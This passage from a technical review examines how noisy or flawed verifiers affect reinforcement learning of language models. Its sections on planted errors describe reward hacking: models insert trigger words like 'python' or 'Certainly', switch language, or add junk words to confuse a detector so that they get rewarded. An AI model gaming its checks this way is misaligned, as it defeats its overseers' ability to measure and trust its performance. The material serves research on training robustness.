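Random flips have reduced performance much more in other experiments. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes two of them. Lv and colleagues flipped rewards question by question and trained with PPO. With 40% of questions flipped, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of math problems, while clean rewards brought it to 75.85%. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

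El Mansouri and colleagues flipped rewards independently, and their models lost between 0.2 and 30.7 points. According to Gupta and Joshi, El Mansouri's team trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, penalized moving away from the starting policy, and left out the clipping that GRPO normally uses. Each of these choices could turn slower learning into a lower score.

Based on the times in the table above, a run with ρ+ = ρ− = 0.2 reduces bad answers from 50% to only 4.7% in the time a clean run needs to reduce them to 1%. An experimenter whose training budget ends both runs at that point will report a loss of nearly four percentage points, which further training would remove.

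More training does not remove a loss caused by the penalty. Many training recipes include a *KL penalty*, which grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current policy and a reference, usually the starting policy. It keeps pulling p back towards its reference value, and learning stops where this pull balances the push from the rewards. Rad and colleagues give the balance as

β × (ln((1 − p)/p) − ln((1 − p_ref)/p_ref)) = η (J/σ) p(1 − p)

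for the two-answer case, where β is the strength of the penalty and p_ref is the reference probability of a bad answer. Suppose p_ref is 0.5 and β is a tenth of η. A perfect verifier then leaves 7% of answers bad, while one with ρ+ = ρ− = 0.2 leaves 15% bad however long training lasts. The guarantee that noisy and clean runs end in the same place therefore fails as soon as there is a KL penalty, even though J is still positive.

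*Clipping* matters when a model makes several updates from the same batch of rollouts. Once a token's probability has moved in the rewarded direction by more than a set fraction, often around 20%, that token no longer contributes to updates from that batch. This limits how far a batch with mistaken rewards can move the policy. In a short test, El Mansouri and colleagues found that restoring clipping raised the score of a model trained with noisy rewards by about 6 points. Rad and colleagues, however, calculated that clipping hardly changes the average update when steps are small. Both can be true if steps are larger in practice, or if clipping helps mainly by reducing the damage from unlucky batches.

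Only clipping has been tested this directly. The training set-up can't explain everything, because losses differed greatly between models in the same study. Differences in the models' starting success rates may explain part of this. With independent flips at 20%, learning begins at 60% of the clean speed for a model that gets half of the questions right, but at 15% for one that gets 1% right. A low starting success rate can therefore slow learning, but it cannot by itself make a model collapse while J is positive, which is what happened to Llama.

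A later controlled study by Egashira and colleagues also had mixed results. Gupta and Joshi report that random errors mostly delayed learning on arithmetic tasks, but that one model, OLMo, ended with lower performance when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers.

### Correcting the update

A designer who knows the error rates can correct for them during training. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted two such corrections to language models. One, the *backward correction*, is the surrogate reward of Wang, Liu and Li, which subtracts ρ+ from the observed reward and divides the result by J.

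The *forward correction* needs only the false-negative rate. It multiplies the gradient for each rollout by a weight that depends on the verdict:

rewarded: ρ−
not rewarded: ρ− − 1

For a good answer, the average weight is (1 − ρ−)ρ− + ρ−(ρ− − 1) = 0. For a bad answer, it is ρ+ρ− + (1 − ρ+)(ρ− − 1) = −J. On average, then, good answers contribute nothing to the update, and bad answers become less likely, which makes good answers more likely. The average update points in the same direction as the clean gradient and is J times as large. Because the method never divides by J, it avoids the large variance that the backward correction has when J is small.

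Neither correction would have any effect if it were applied to the rewards before GRPO's usual scoring. With ρ+ = 0.1 and ρ− = 0.2, the backward correction turns an observed 1 into 1.29 and an observed 0 into −0.14. If two of eight rollouts earn a reward, the group mean is 0.21 and the standard deviation is 0.62, so a rewarded rollout gets an advantage of (1.29 − 0.21)/0.62 = 1.73, the same as without the correction. GRPO subtracts the mean, which removes any constant the correction added, and divides by the standard deviation, which removes any factor the correction multiplied by.

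The correction therefore has to follow this step or replace it. Gupta and Joshi describe correcting after the step, but the revised version of the paper describes replacing it. For the backward correction, Cai and colleagues subtract the average corrected reward of the other rollouts in the group and divide by a fixed or slowly changing scale. They use the forward weights directly in the update, without subtracting a group mean.

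Designers rarely know ρ−, so Cai and colleagues estimate it during training. A rule-based checker gives the rewards, and a small language model rechecks a random sample of the answers the checker rejects. Suppose the checker accepts 100 answers, and the model rechecks a tenth of the rejected ones and finds 4 that were correct. That suggests the checker rejected about 40 correct answers in all, which gives an estimate for ρ− of 40/140, or 29%. The method assumes that the answers the checker accepts are correct.

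They tested this with a real checker on four models. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved across six mathematics benchmarks. For the "second look" column, the small model's verdicts replaced the checker's rejections, and the update was not corrected.

| Model | Untrained | Checker only | Second look | Forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
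| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction gained 1.4 to 2.4 points over the checker alone. Using the second look to overturn rejections lowered the score for three of the four models, perhaps because the small model also accepted some wrong answers. In separate tests with artificial errors at ρ+ = 0.1 and ρ− = 0.2, training with either correction worked nearly as well as training with clean rewards.

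It is less clear that these gains come from correcting the errors. The forward weight equals the observed reward minus (1 − ρ−), so the correction subtracts a constant baseline. As Cai and colleagues acknowledge, any other constant would give the same average update direction. The choice of constant matters only through noise, clipping and other parts of a real training run.

The constant baseline may still be a good choice. It equals 1 − ρ−, the average observed reward of a model that answers everything correctly. Chung and colleagues found that high baselines keep an agent from committing early to a mediocre action, and the forward correction may help for the same reason. This would also explain why the forward correction's results hardly changed when Cai and colleagues gave it a wrong value for ρ−, while the backward correction got worse when they overestimated the error rates.

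Both corrections also drop GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which the uncorrected runs keep. None of the five conditions in the test with artificial errors dropped the division without also applying a correction, so the test does not separate the effect of the correction from the effect of dropping the division.

The corrections helped most when the errors were not fully random. Cai and colleagues set ρ+ to 0.2 and ρ− to either 0.05 or 0.45 depending on the answer's format, and the same answer to the same question always received the same verdict. Without correction, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B fell from 20.3% to 17.6%, even though J was positive for both formats. It rose to 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one. However, Gupta and Joshi report a later test in which the reference answers contained the model's own typical mistakes, and the forward correction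 failed even with the true error rates.

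## Language-model training with reward errors that follow a pattern

If a verifier's errors depend on the wording, format or length of an answer, a language model can change the error rate by changing how it writes. The error rate before training is then a poor guide to the error rate during training. If the errors are random, how the model writes has no effect on how often they occur.

### An arithmetic task with planted errors

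Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these answers exactly, so the researchers could add errors to the verifier on purpose and still measure how many answers were actually correct. They trained each model for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, using 64 new problems per step and four rollouts per problem.

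Besides random errors, they planted systematic ones, in which the verifier did one of the following:

- rejected correct answers that contained a common formatting mark for formulas, or those that lacked it
- rejected correct answers written in English
- accepted wrong answers within a set distance of the right one
- accepted any answer that contained a chosen word

They sorted the runs into four outcomes. An *ideal* run has almost no verifier errors. In a *delayed* run, accuracy lags behind the ideal run but ends near the same level. In a *plateau*, accuracy rises but stops well short of that level. In a *collapse*, accuracy eventually falls, usually to almost nothing.

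The table shows the average percentage of correct attempts on 500 new problems.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 20.6 | 16.2 | |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 | Ideal |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 | Delay |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers with the formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 | Delay |
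| Rejects correct answers without the mark | 85.1 | 84.6 | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 | Collapse |

Some of the OLMo runs were still 9 to 14 points behind when training stopped, so "delay" is too mild a label for them. Repeat runs with three random seeds and a shorter test with a 32-billion-parameter model produced the same main outcomes.

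### Why false negatives delay learning and false positives can end it

A verifier that makes only false negatives never rewards a wrong answer. If it rejects correct answers in one format, the model gets more reward by switching to another format, and the errors then disappear. This happened even when the verifier rejected every answer in English, which made the false-negative rate almost 100% at the start. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language-detection program. Both models then improved at arithmetic, although later than with the other false negatives. But if a verifier rejects every answer to a category of problems, the model cannot avoid the error and learns nothing from those problems.

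False positives can give the wrong behaviour a higher average reward than the right one. Suppose that in the two-action example, the verifier always rewards the worse action and makes no other mistakes. The average observed reward is then 0.7 for the better action and 1 for the worse one, so the agent learns to take the worse action. Random false positives alone could not have this effect, because without false negatives J is 1 − ρ+, which is never negative.

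A language model is in a similar situation when a certain word guarantees a reward. At the start of training, ordinary answers earn a reward about 20% of the time, while answers containing the word always earn one. This makes the word an exploitable false positive, a systematic error that the model can produce often enough for training to reinforce it. Once all four rollouts for a problem contain the word, they earn equal rewards, and the model learns nothing more about arithmetic from that problem. Accepting near-misses had the same effect, and almost every wrong answer earned a reward by about step 50.

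The effect on accuracy depends on what else changes when the model uses the word. Models that learned to open with "Certainly" mostly still reasoned correctly. Qwen got 64.3% of its attempts right and solved 90% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 91% after clean training. With "python" as the trigger, the models wrote Python code followed by a made-up output. In one example, the model answered −33.054 for the sum above, whose correct answer is 79.637. Training reinforced this habit along with the word, and Qwen's accuracy fell to 0.6%.

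### Which triggers do the most damage

Egashira and colleagues measured whether a trigger goes with good or bad answers by its *conditional advantage*:

C(t) = average of A\*(y) over all answers y that contain trigger t

Here A\*(y) is the advantage that answer y would have under a perfect verifier. In the earlier group of eight rollouts, two of which were correct, each correct rollout had an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one had −0.58. A trigger that appears in one correct and one wrong rollout therefore has a conditional advantage of +0.58, while a trigger that appears only in wrong rollouts has a conditional advantage of −0.58.

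To test this measure, they looked for three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's answers. They then trained about 60 models, each with a verifier that accepted any answer containing one particular phrase. These four runs illustrate the pattern:

| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Frequency at the start | Final true reward | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
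| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 | To use the phrase at each addition |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 | To use the phrase in correct working |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 | To solve problems without the phrase |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 | To repeat the instructions endlessly |

Phrases that appeared with correct answers spread during training and led to plateaus, even if they were rare at first. Phrases that appeared with wrong answers caused a collapse if they were common at the start and faded if they were rare. One possible reason is that the model learns arithmetic and the trigger at the same time. A guaranteed reward is much higher than the average reward for an ordinary answer when the model solves 20% of problems, but only slightly higher when it solves 90%. A rare trigger may not spread before most of this advantage is gone.

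This explanation is less well supported for single words, which followed the trend less consistently than phrases did. Total collapse also occurred with a trigger that initially produced very few false positives.

### Fewer errors can do more harm

Removing some of a verifier's errors can make training worse, so the overall error rate does not determine the outcome by itself. In one test, Egashira and colleagues took a verifier that accepted near-misses on both sides of the right answer and made it accept them on one side only. This removed errors and added none, but the trained models were less accurate, especially OLMo. Aiming for the right answer is the safest policy when the verifier accepts near-misses on both sides, but when it accepts them on only one side, aiming slightly toward that side is safer.

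The outcome also depended on the model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python", so that trigger did no harm. However, accepting near-misses made this model collapse at every tolerance except the smallest, 0.01% of the right answer. Egashira and colleagues suggest that it could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them did little to improve it. When the verifier rejected English and also accepted wrong answers containing "Certainly", Qwen3 switched to Chinese, stopped using the word and was only delayed, while OLMo collapsed.

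Some patterns are hard to exploit. When the verifier accepted any answer whose length fell within a certain range, the false-positive rate usually stayed below 30% and the errors only delayed learning. They did more harm when the range was near 300, the average answer length after clean training.

A trigger also does less harm if it works only some of the time. When "python" earned a reward in 80% of cases, neither model collapsed completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, began to recover after about 100 steps and ended below the level reached with a clean verifier. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the trigger, and training was almost as good as with the clean verifier. This makes sense because once a model can solve more than half of the problems, a trigger that works half the time earns less reward on average than solving them.

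Occasionally using a perfect verifier can also help. When it was used at every tenth step, runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it at every second step. In most cases the models kept using the trigger but combined it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then rewarded every answer, which provided no learning signal, so the models learned only from the steps with the perfect verifier.

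### Wrong answers in the answer key

A wrong entry in the answer key affects only one problem, unlike a trigger word, which works on every problem. But the wrong entry causes the same grading error each time that problem comes up, so the errors don't average out.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, reported that reward errors that follow a pattern did surprisingly little harm. They built an answer key from wrong answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B and trained the same model on it. The model's score on MATH-500 was within 5% of its score after training on correct answers.

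In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked 20 of these supposedly wrong answers and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program had failed to recognize a correct answer written in a different form. They used GPT-5 Pro to list all valid answers to each problem, then removed every entry that matched one. This removed 16.4% of the entries and left 12,769 problems. Finally, they checked 100 of the automatic judge's decisions by hand and found no errors, which puts its error rate below about 3%.

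The model trained on the remaining wrong answers scored lower than the one trained on correct answers, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME competition problems and 8.5 on AMC competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded just for putting an answer in a box. With random whole numbers as the answer key, scores fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below those of the untrained model.

With a completely wrong key, correct answers never earn a reward, so ρ− is 1 and J is −ρ+. Under the theory of random errors, the model should then get worse. Its accuracy on a single attempt rose instead, perhaps because it learned the expected answer format. But when it had several attempts at each problem, the share of problems it solved was up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model's.

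The model could easily repeat the wrong answers because it had produced them itself. It earned 149% more reward on average from the wrong key than from the correct one, and its answers became less varied. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop". The average loss grew steadily with the share of wrong entries, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

They also tested five modified versions of GRPO with half of the entries in the answer key wrong. None gained more than 2 points over ordinary GRPO on every benchmark, and all stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on correct answers. One was Cai and colleagues' forward correction, which was given the true error rate but assumes that every wrong answer is equally likely to earn a reward. Here each wrong entry rewards one particular wrong answer, often the one the model is most likely to give. An algorithm that receives only the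 rewards cannot distinguish that answer from a correct one.

Human errors had a similar effect. BIRD is a dataset for training models to turn questions into database queries. Zhu and Kang reviewed the reference queries in 600 of its examples and corrected 372 of them (62%), with a second person checking each correction. They trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on the original and the corrected examples. The models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the originals, measured on a test set that other researchers had corrected. The forward correction again brought no consistent improvement.

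### Gains from random rewards

Zhu and Kang's findings do not affect another result of Shao and colleagues, from training in which a coin toss determined every reward. Both error rates are then 0.5, so J is zero. According to *Spurious Rewards*, this training still raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi note that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and that the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer test. Researchers have proposed clipping, contaminated test data and the strength of the model as explanations for the gains.

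**Clipping.** Shao and colleagues argued that GRPO's clipping strengthens whatever the model already tends to write. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain this using a token with a probability of 0.85. With a limit of 20%, clipping blocks further decreases once the probability drops below 0.68. It would block further increases only above 1.02, which is impossible, so random rewards push the token's probability up on average. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the effects of blocking increases and decreases can cancel. Shao and colleagues suggested that in Qwen2.5-Math, clipping strengthens a useful habit of reasoning in the style of computer code.

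Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, tested this explanation by turning clipping off. The model often still improved without clipping, and its score sometimes declined with clipping on. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. The researchers also calculated that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. That calculation is weaker evidence than the training runs, because the unclipped part averages zero under random rewards, while a small but consistent push from clipping can add up over hundreds of steps.

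**Contaminated test data.** Random rewards might help the model recall test problems and solutions if it saw them before this training. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also proposes this explanation. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The Qwen model also answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems correctly. It reproduced none of the problems from a test published after its release.

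They then trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have seen before. Correct rewards brought steady improvement, while random rewards brought small, unstable gains that faded as the problems got longer. Rewarding only wrong answers quickly ruined the model, as the theory predicts for a J of −1.

Wu and colleagues also found that the usual chat format lowered the untrained model's score. Much of the apparent gain from training only returned the model to the score it could already reach without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised a similar concern when they compared scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized ones.

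**Model strength.** Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards do less damage to a model that is usually right. In a group of G rollouts with n correct ones, random rewards cost the correct rollouts an average total advantage, before dividing by the standard deviation, of

n(G − n)/G

In a group of 16 rollouts, this loss is 4 when eight are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. It equals the total advantage that correct rewards would have given, since random rewards give zero advantage on average. The loss is small for a strong model because that model has little left to learn. It is also the same with two correct rollouts as with 14. The formula can help explain why strong models are more stable under random rewards, but not why they improve.

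The experiments support this explanation better than the formula does. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training with random rewards and no clipping, before training became unstable. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had no comparable gain, even though it may also have seen the test problems, which suggests that contamination alone is not enough to produce such a gain. However, Chen and colleagues say that the models behind the improved Llama version also show signs of contamination on MATH-500, so contamination may still have contributed.

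Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, where they found gains from random rewards on newly generated problems. They trained two saved versions of OLMo-2-7B on identical answers with identical random rewards. One version came from the end of general pre-training, and the other from early in the next stage, which used more high-quality and task-focused text. They did 16 runs for each combination.

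| Source of the answers | Model in training | Starting accuracy | Average gain, in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from both sets of answers. Both versions had the same number of wrong answers that happened to earn a reward, so Chen and colleagues' mechanism cannot explain the difference. The later version was still the stronger of the two, so strength in a broader sense may matter.

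The averages are more informative than the best runs. In the second row, the run that reached 80% accounts for most of the average gain, and the other 15 runs gained only about 0.4 points on average. Random updates moved the policy in many directions, and one happened to be very good. In the last row, the 15 runs other than the best gained nearly 12 points on average, so the gain does not depend on a single run.

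Mao and colleagues also replaced the math questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. The models could not have learned arithmetic from meaningless questions, so they probably learned to make better use of skills they already had.

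None of the three explanations covers all of these results. Contamination makes the original MATH-500 gains hard to interpret, but it does not explain the gains on new problems. Clipping is not necessary for the gains, and the model's strength does not explain how random rewards improve it. The evidence consistently indicates that the gains depend heavily on what the model could do before training.

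### Does it matter most whether the model can find the error?

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the harm from a verifier error depends less on its rate than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it. For example, models in training have found and exploited weaknesses in language models that serve as judges. Gupta and Joshi also explain why Plesner and colleagues found an imperfect verifier "good enough" while Zhu and Kang found noisy data destructive. The first study used random flips, while the second used wrong answers that follow the model's own mistakes.

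The arithmetic experiments largely support the survey's main conclusion. The "python" trigger had no effect on a model that never wrote the word, and removing half of the accepted near-misses made training worse. But the models found and reproduced both "Certainly" and "python", and only "python" led to a collapse. It ruined training when it always worked and did almost no harm when it worked half the time.

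Gupta and Joshi say in summary that the drop in accuracy follows the trigger's conditional advantage multiplied by its initial frequency. The four phrases in the table above do not fit this rule. In order of increasing product, from "reason step by" to "to the result", the final rewards are 0.02, 0.89, 0.72 and 0.68. The phrase with the best final reward has a negative product, and the two with positive products led to plateaus.

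Zhu and Kang's results are harder to reconcile with the survey's conclusion. Gupta and Joshi list the wrong answer keys among errors that the policy cannot exploit, although the model earned far more reward from the wrong key than from the correct one. If these errors count as exploitable, they are a case where the damage rose steadily with the error rate. This is probably because repeating a wrong answer to one problem earns nothing on the next, so the harm depends on how many entries in the key are wrong. A trigger word, by contrast, works on every problem, so a model needs to discover it only once.

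The rule does not explain some results. Random flips contain no pattern for the model to find, but Llama-3.1-8B still collapsed with 30% of questions flipped. Coin-toss rewards contain no pattern either, and they improved some models. Whether a model can exploit an error is a good first question about systematic false positives, but the answer alone does not predict the result of training.

The range of models is also narrow. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Most of the tasks were mathematical, and few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters. Contamination casts doubt on any result that relies on Qwen2.5-Math and MATH-500, including part of Zhu and Kang's evidence. Their other tests included competition problems published after the model, and three of the five models in their database experiment were not from the Qwen family. The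 arithmetic study used fresh problems and included OLMo, but it tested only one simple task, with errors the researchers designed.

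## Language-model training with one reward for many steps

GRPO gives every step of a rollout the same credit, so it can reinforce wrong steps even when the verifier judges the final answer correctly. Suppose a model tries to solve an equation in five steps, the verifier makes no mistakes, and two of eight rollouts reach the right answer. The table shows one successful rollout and one failed rollout, with the advantages from the earlier group of eight.

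| Step | Successful rollout | Credit | Failed rollout | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets up the equation | +1.73 | Sets up the equation | −0.58 |
| 2 | Makes an arithmetic mistake | +1.73 | Calculates correctly | −0.58 |
| 3 | Notices and corrects it | +1.73 | Simplifies correctly | −0.58 |
| 4 | Simplifies correctly | +1.73 | Isolates x correctly | −0.58 |
| 5 | Gives the right answer | +1.73 | Drops a minus sign | −0.58 |

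The update makes the arithmetic mistake more likely, along with the sound steps around it, and makes the four sound steps of the failed rollout less likely. The first step gains credit in one rollout and loses it in the other, even though it is the same in both.

### When averaging corrects the credit

Suppose the model makes the arithmetic mistake in half of its rollouts. It succeeds in 10% of the rollouts with the mistake and 40% of those with the correct calculation, so its overall success rate is 25%. In large groups, rollouts with the mistake get an advantage of +1.73 in a tenth of cases and −0.58 in the rest, which averages −0.35. Rollouts with the correct calculation average +0.35, so the average update makes the correct calculation more likely.

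The number of rollouts needed to detect a mistake depends on how much the mistake lowers the success rate. By the normal approximation, about 10 rollouts with the mistake and 10 without it are enough to distinguish success rates of 10% and 40%. If the mistake only lowers the success rate from 26% to 24%, it takes about 2,500 of each.

Averaging cannot help when every rollout in a group fails, because all the advantages are zero. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) found in *InT* that more than 80% of groups had no successful rollout at the start of training on a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems.

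Even with unlimited rollouts, a step's average credit measures only how much the step raises the chance of a correct final answer, given how the current model continues. A guess can therefore get as much credit as sound reasoning. A mistake is not penalized if the model always corrects it later, and a good question gets no credit if the model ignores the reply.

### Lucky guesses

A random guess on a four-option question is right 25% of the time. If the designer wants sound reasoning, the reward for a lucky guess is a false positive. A small model can exploit these false positives when its reasoning leads to the right option only 20% of the time, because guessing then earns more reward on average, and more data only reinforces the guessing.

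Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, argue that GRPO magnifies this problem. With binary rewards, the advantage of a correct rollout is √(wrong rollouts / correct rollouts). In a group of 16, a single correct rollout gets 3.87, compared with 1 when eight are correct, whether or not the model guessed. They write the success rate as

p = p_r + (1 − p_r) × p_g

where p_r is the probability of reaching the answer by reasoning and p_g the probability of hitting it otherwise. If a model reasons its way to the answer 10% of the time and otherwise picks one of four options at random, 32.5% of its rollouts are correct, and more than two-thirds of those are guesses.

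Their alternative, SignBalance, gives each correct rollout +1 and each wrong one the negative of the ratio of correct to wrong rollouts. This equals GRPO's advantage multiplied by √(correct/wrong), so it reduces the weight of questions the model rarely gets right and raises the weight of those it usually gets right. Within a group, a correct guess still gets the same value as a correct reasoned answer.

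The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on about 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, with 16 rollouts per problem. The average score on eight tests was 36.6% with SignBalance and 34.2% with GRPO. The gains over GRPO were largest on multiple-choice tests, with SAT-Math rising from 65.6% to 71.9% and AQuA from 29.5% to 35.4%. MATH-500 fell from 56.6% to 53.6%. The SAT-Math scores are consistent with a 64-question test, on which the gain would be four questions. For each run, the researchers also reported the checkpoint with the best average on these same tests. With a 3-billion-parameter model and a partly different set of tests, the average gain was one point.

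A reduction in rewarded guesses probably does not explain these gains. The researchers estimated guessing from chance rates rather than identifying guesses in actual rollouts. The training problems were also hard to guess. The researchers class 56% of the answers as "bounded", meaning that they come from a limited set such as the whole numbers from −10 to 10, but by their figures a random guess of the right type would solve only about 1.5% of the training problems. Always answering "2" would solve 2.7%. They give a score of 20.6% for choosing at random among the ten most common answers, but this must be the share of problems that those ten answers cover together. A random choice among them would score about a tenth of that.

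### Tool errors in successful runs

A model that can run Python code often writes a program that fails, reads the error message and tries again. If the final answer is right, GRPO reinforces the failed program too. If the model nearly always recovers, a failed program barely affects whether the final answer is right, so its average credit is close to zero and training does little to prevent such failures.

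Xu, Chen and Li (2026), in *CLEANER*, remove such errors from the rollouts before the update:

1. When a program fails, the model sees the error message and gets up to three attempts at a correction.
2. If a correction runs, the method goes back to the failure and puts the corrected program in its place.
3. If the two programs are similar, the original reasoning stays. If they differ a lot, the reasoning that came with the correction replaces it.
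4. The method recalculates the probability of the new text given the cleaned history, and the model trains on the result.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 was trained for 250 steps with a variant of GRPO, with and without this cleaning. In the main comparison, rollback also ran during testing, which gave the model trained with cleaning extra help. A separate test switched rollback off. The table shows the percentage of first attempts that were correct.

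| Test | Ordinary training | Cleaned training, rollback off | Cleaned training, rollback on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 66.7 | 72.1 | 72.7 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 59.4 | 64.6 | 67.1 |
| GPQA (science) | 56.9 | 59.8 | 60.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 26.6 | 26.6 | 26.8 |

Part of the remaining gain depends on the learning rate. When Xu and colleagues halved it, ordinary training rose to 63.3% on AIME 2025 and cleaned training's lead there shrank to 0.9 points, even though the rollback apparently stayed on. On AIME 2024, the lead was still 3.9 points.

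Cleaning also removes misleading error messages from the text that the model reads while it works, so the gains may not come from better credit assignment alone. The researchers also tried using the deleted errors as negative examples. This should help if credit assignment is the main problem, but it brought no improvement. For a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they left 30% of the rollouts uncleaned so it would keep its ability to debug.

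### Useful questions that earn nothing

A doctor asks a patient which medicines he takes, and the patient says he has taken isoniazid, an antibiotic, for six months. The question was good, but if the doctor ignores the answer and gets the diagnosis wrong, an outcome reward penalizes the question too.

Suppose an agent can ask a question to learn a fact, and it succeeds 30% of the time without the fact and 90% of the time when it uses it. If the agent always used the reply, asking would raise its success rate by 60 percentage points. If it uses the reply only one time in ten, asking raises the rate by 6 points, so the agent needs at least 100 times as many tries to learn that the question is useful. And if it rarely asks, it gets few chances to learn to use the replies. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this trap *information self-locking* in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement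 Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*. They proved, under several assumptions, that when an agent is weak at both choosing questions and using replies, the amount one update improves its choice of questions is at most proportional to its current ability to use replies. The agent therefore stays in the trap for some minimum number of updates.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with PPO to diagnose a simulated patient and, in a separate task, to infer a user's preferences by asking for comparisons. Rewards rose in both tasks, but the agent's questions did not become more informative. When they kept the questions fixed and had a stronger model or a set of rules interpret the replies, informative questions correlated much more closely with success.

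In the diagnosis task, they also replaced every reply from the patient with "Unknown". The untrained model's score fell by 10.75 points, and the trained model's fell by only 5.5. Training had improved the diagnoses partly by making the agent rely more on what it knew before asking anything.

Their remedy labels each step as helpful, unhelpful or neither. In the diagnosis task, a question is helpful if the patient reveals something new, and an update is helpful if the agent's stated confidence in the true diagnosis rises. In a rollout with P helpful and N unhelpful steps, the remedy adds λ/P to the advantage of each helpful step and subtracts λ/N from that of each unhelpful one, where λ sets the size of the adjustment. The score rose from 50.5% to 61.3% in the diagnosis task and from 18.3% to 80.3% in one version of the preference task. But the labels for updates depend on the right answer,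 so the agent receives information at every step that ordinary training provides only at the end.

### Replacing the first wrong step

InT, short for intervention training, extracts a training signal from failed solutions. It requires a reference solution for each problem:

1. The model attempts the problem and fails.
2. The same model compares its attempt with the reference solution, finds the first wrong step and writes a replacement for that step alone. The researchers discard replacements that contain the final answer.
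3. The model continues from the replacement 32 times, and the researchers keep the replacement if at least one continuation succeeds.
4. The model trains by imitation on the sound steps and the replacement, but not on the continuation.
5. Ordinary GRPO training follows.

The first four steps of the failed five-step rollout would become examples to imitate, and a correct fifth step would replace the one that dropped the minus sign.

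Yang and colleagues tested the replacements on 334 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 had failed to solve in 128 attempts. They sampled 32 new solutions for each problem from different starting points.

| Starting point | Correct solutions | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 0.098% | 40 |
| Steps before the error | 0.073% | 31 |
| The same steps plus the error | 0.071% | 29 |
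| The same steps plus a replacement | 1.56% | 80 |
| The same, but written without the reference solution | 0.17% | 47 |

The second and third rows are nearly equal, so removing the wrong step made almost no difference by itself. The improvement came from what replaced the step, and most of that improvement required the reference solution. The experiment therefore shows the value of a good hint at the right place more clearly than the value of penalizing the step that was wrong.

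In a test on 235 other problems, a model trained on the sound steps and the replacement solved 202 at least once, but only 111 when the training text also included the continuation. Yang and colleagues suggest that copying complete solutions narrows what the model later explores.

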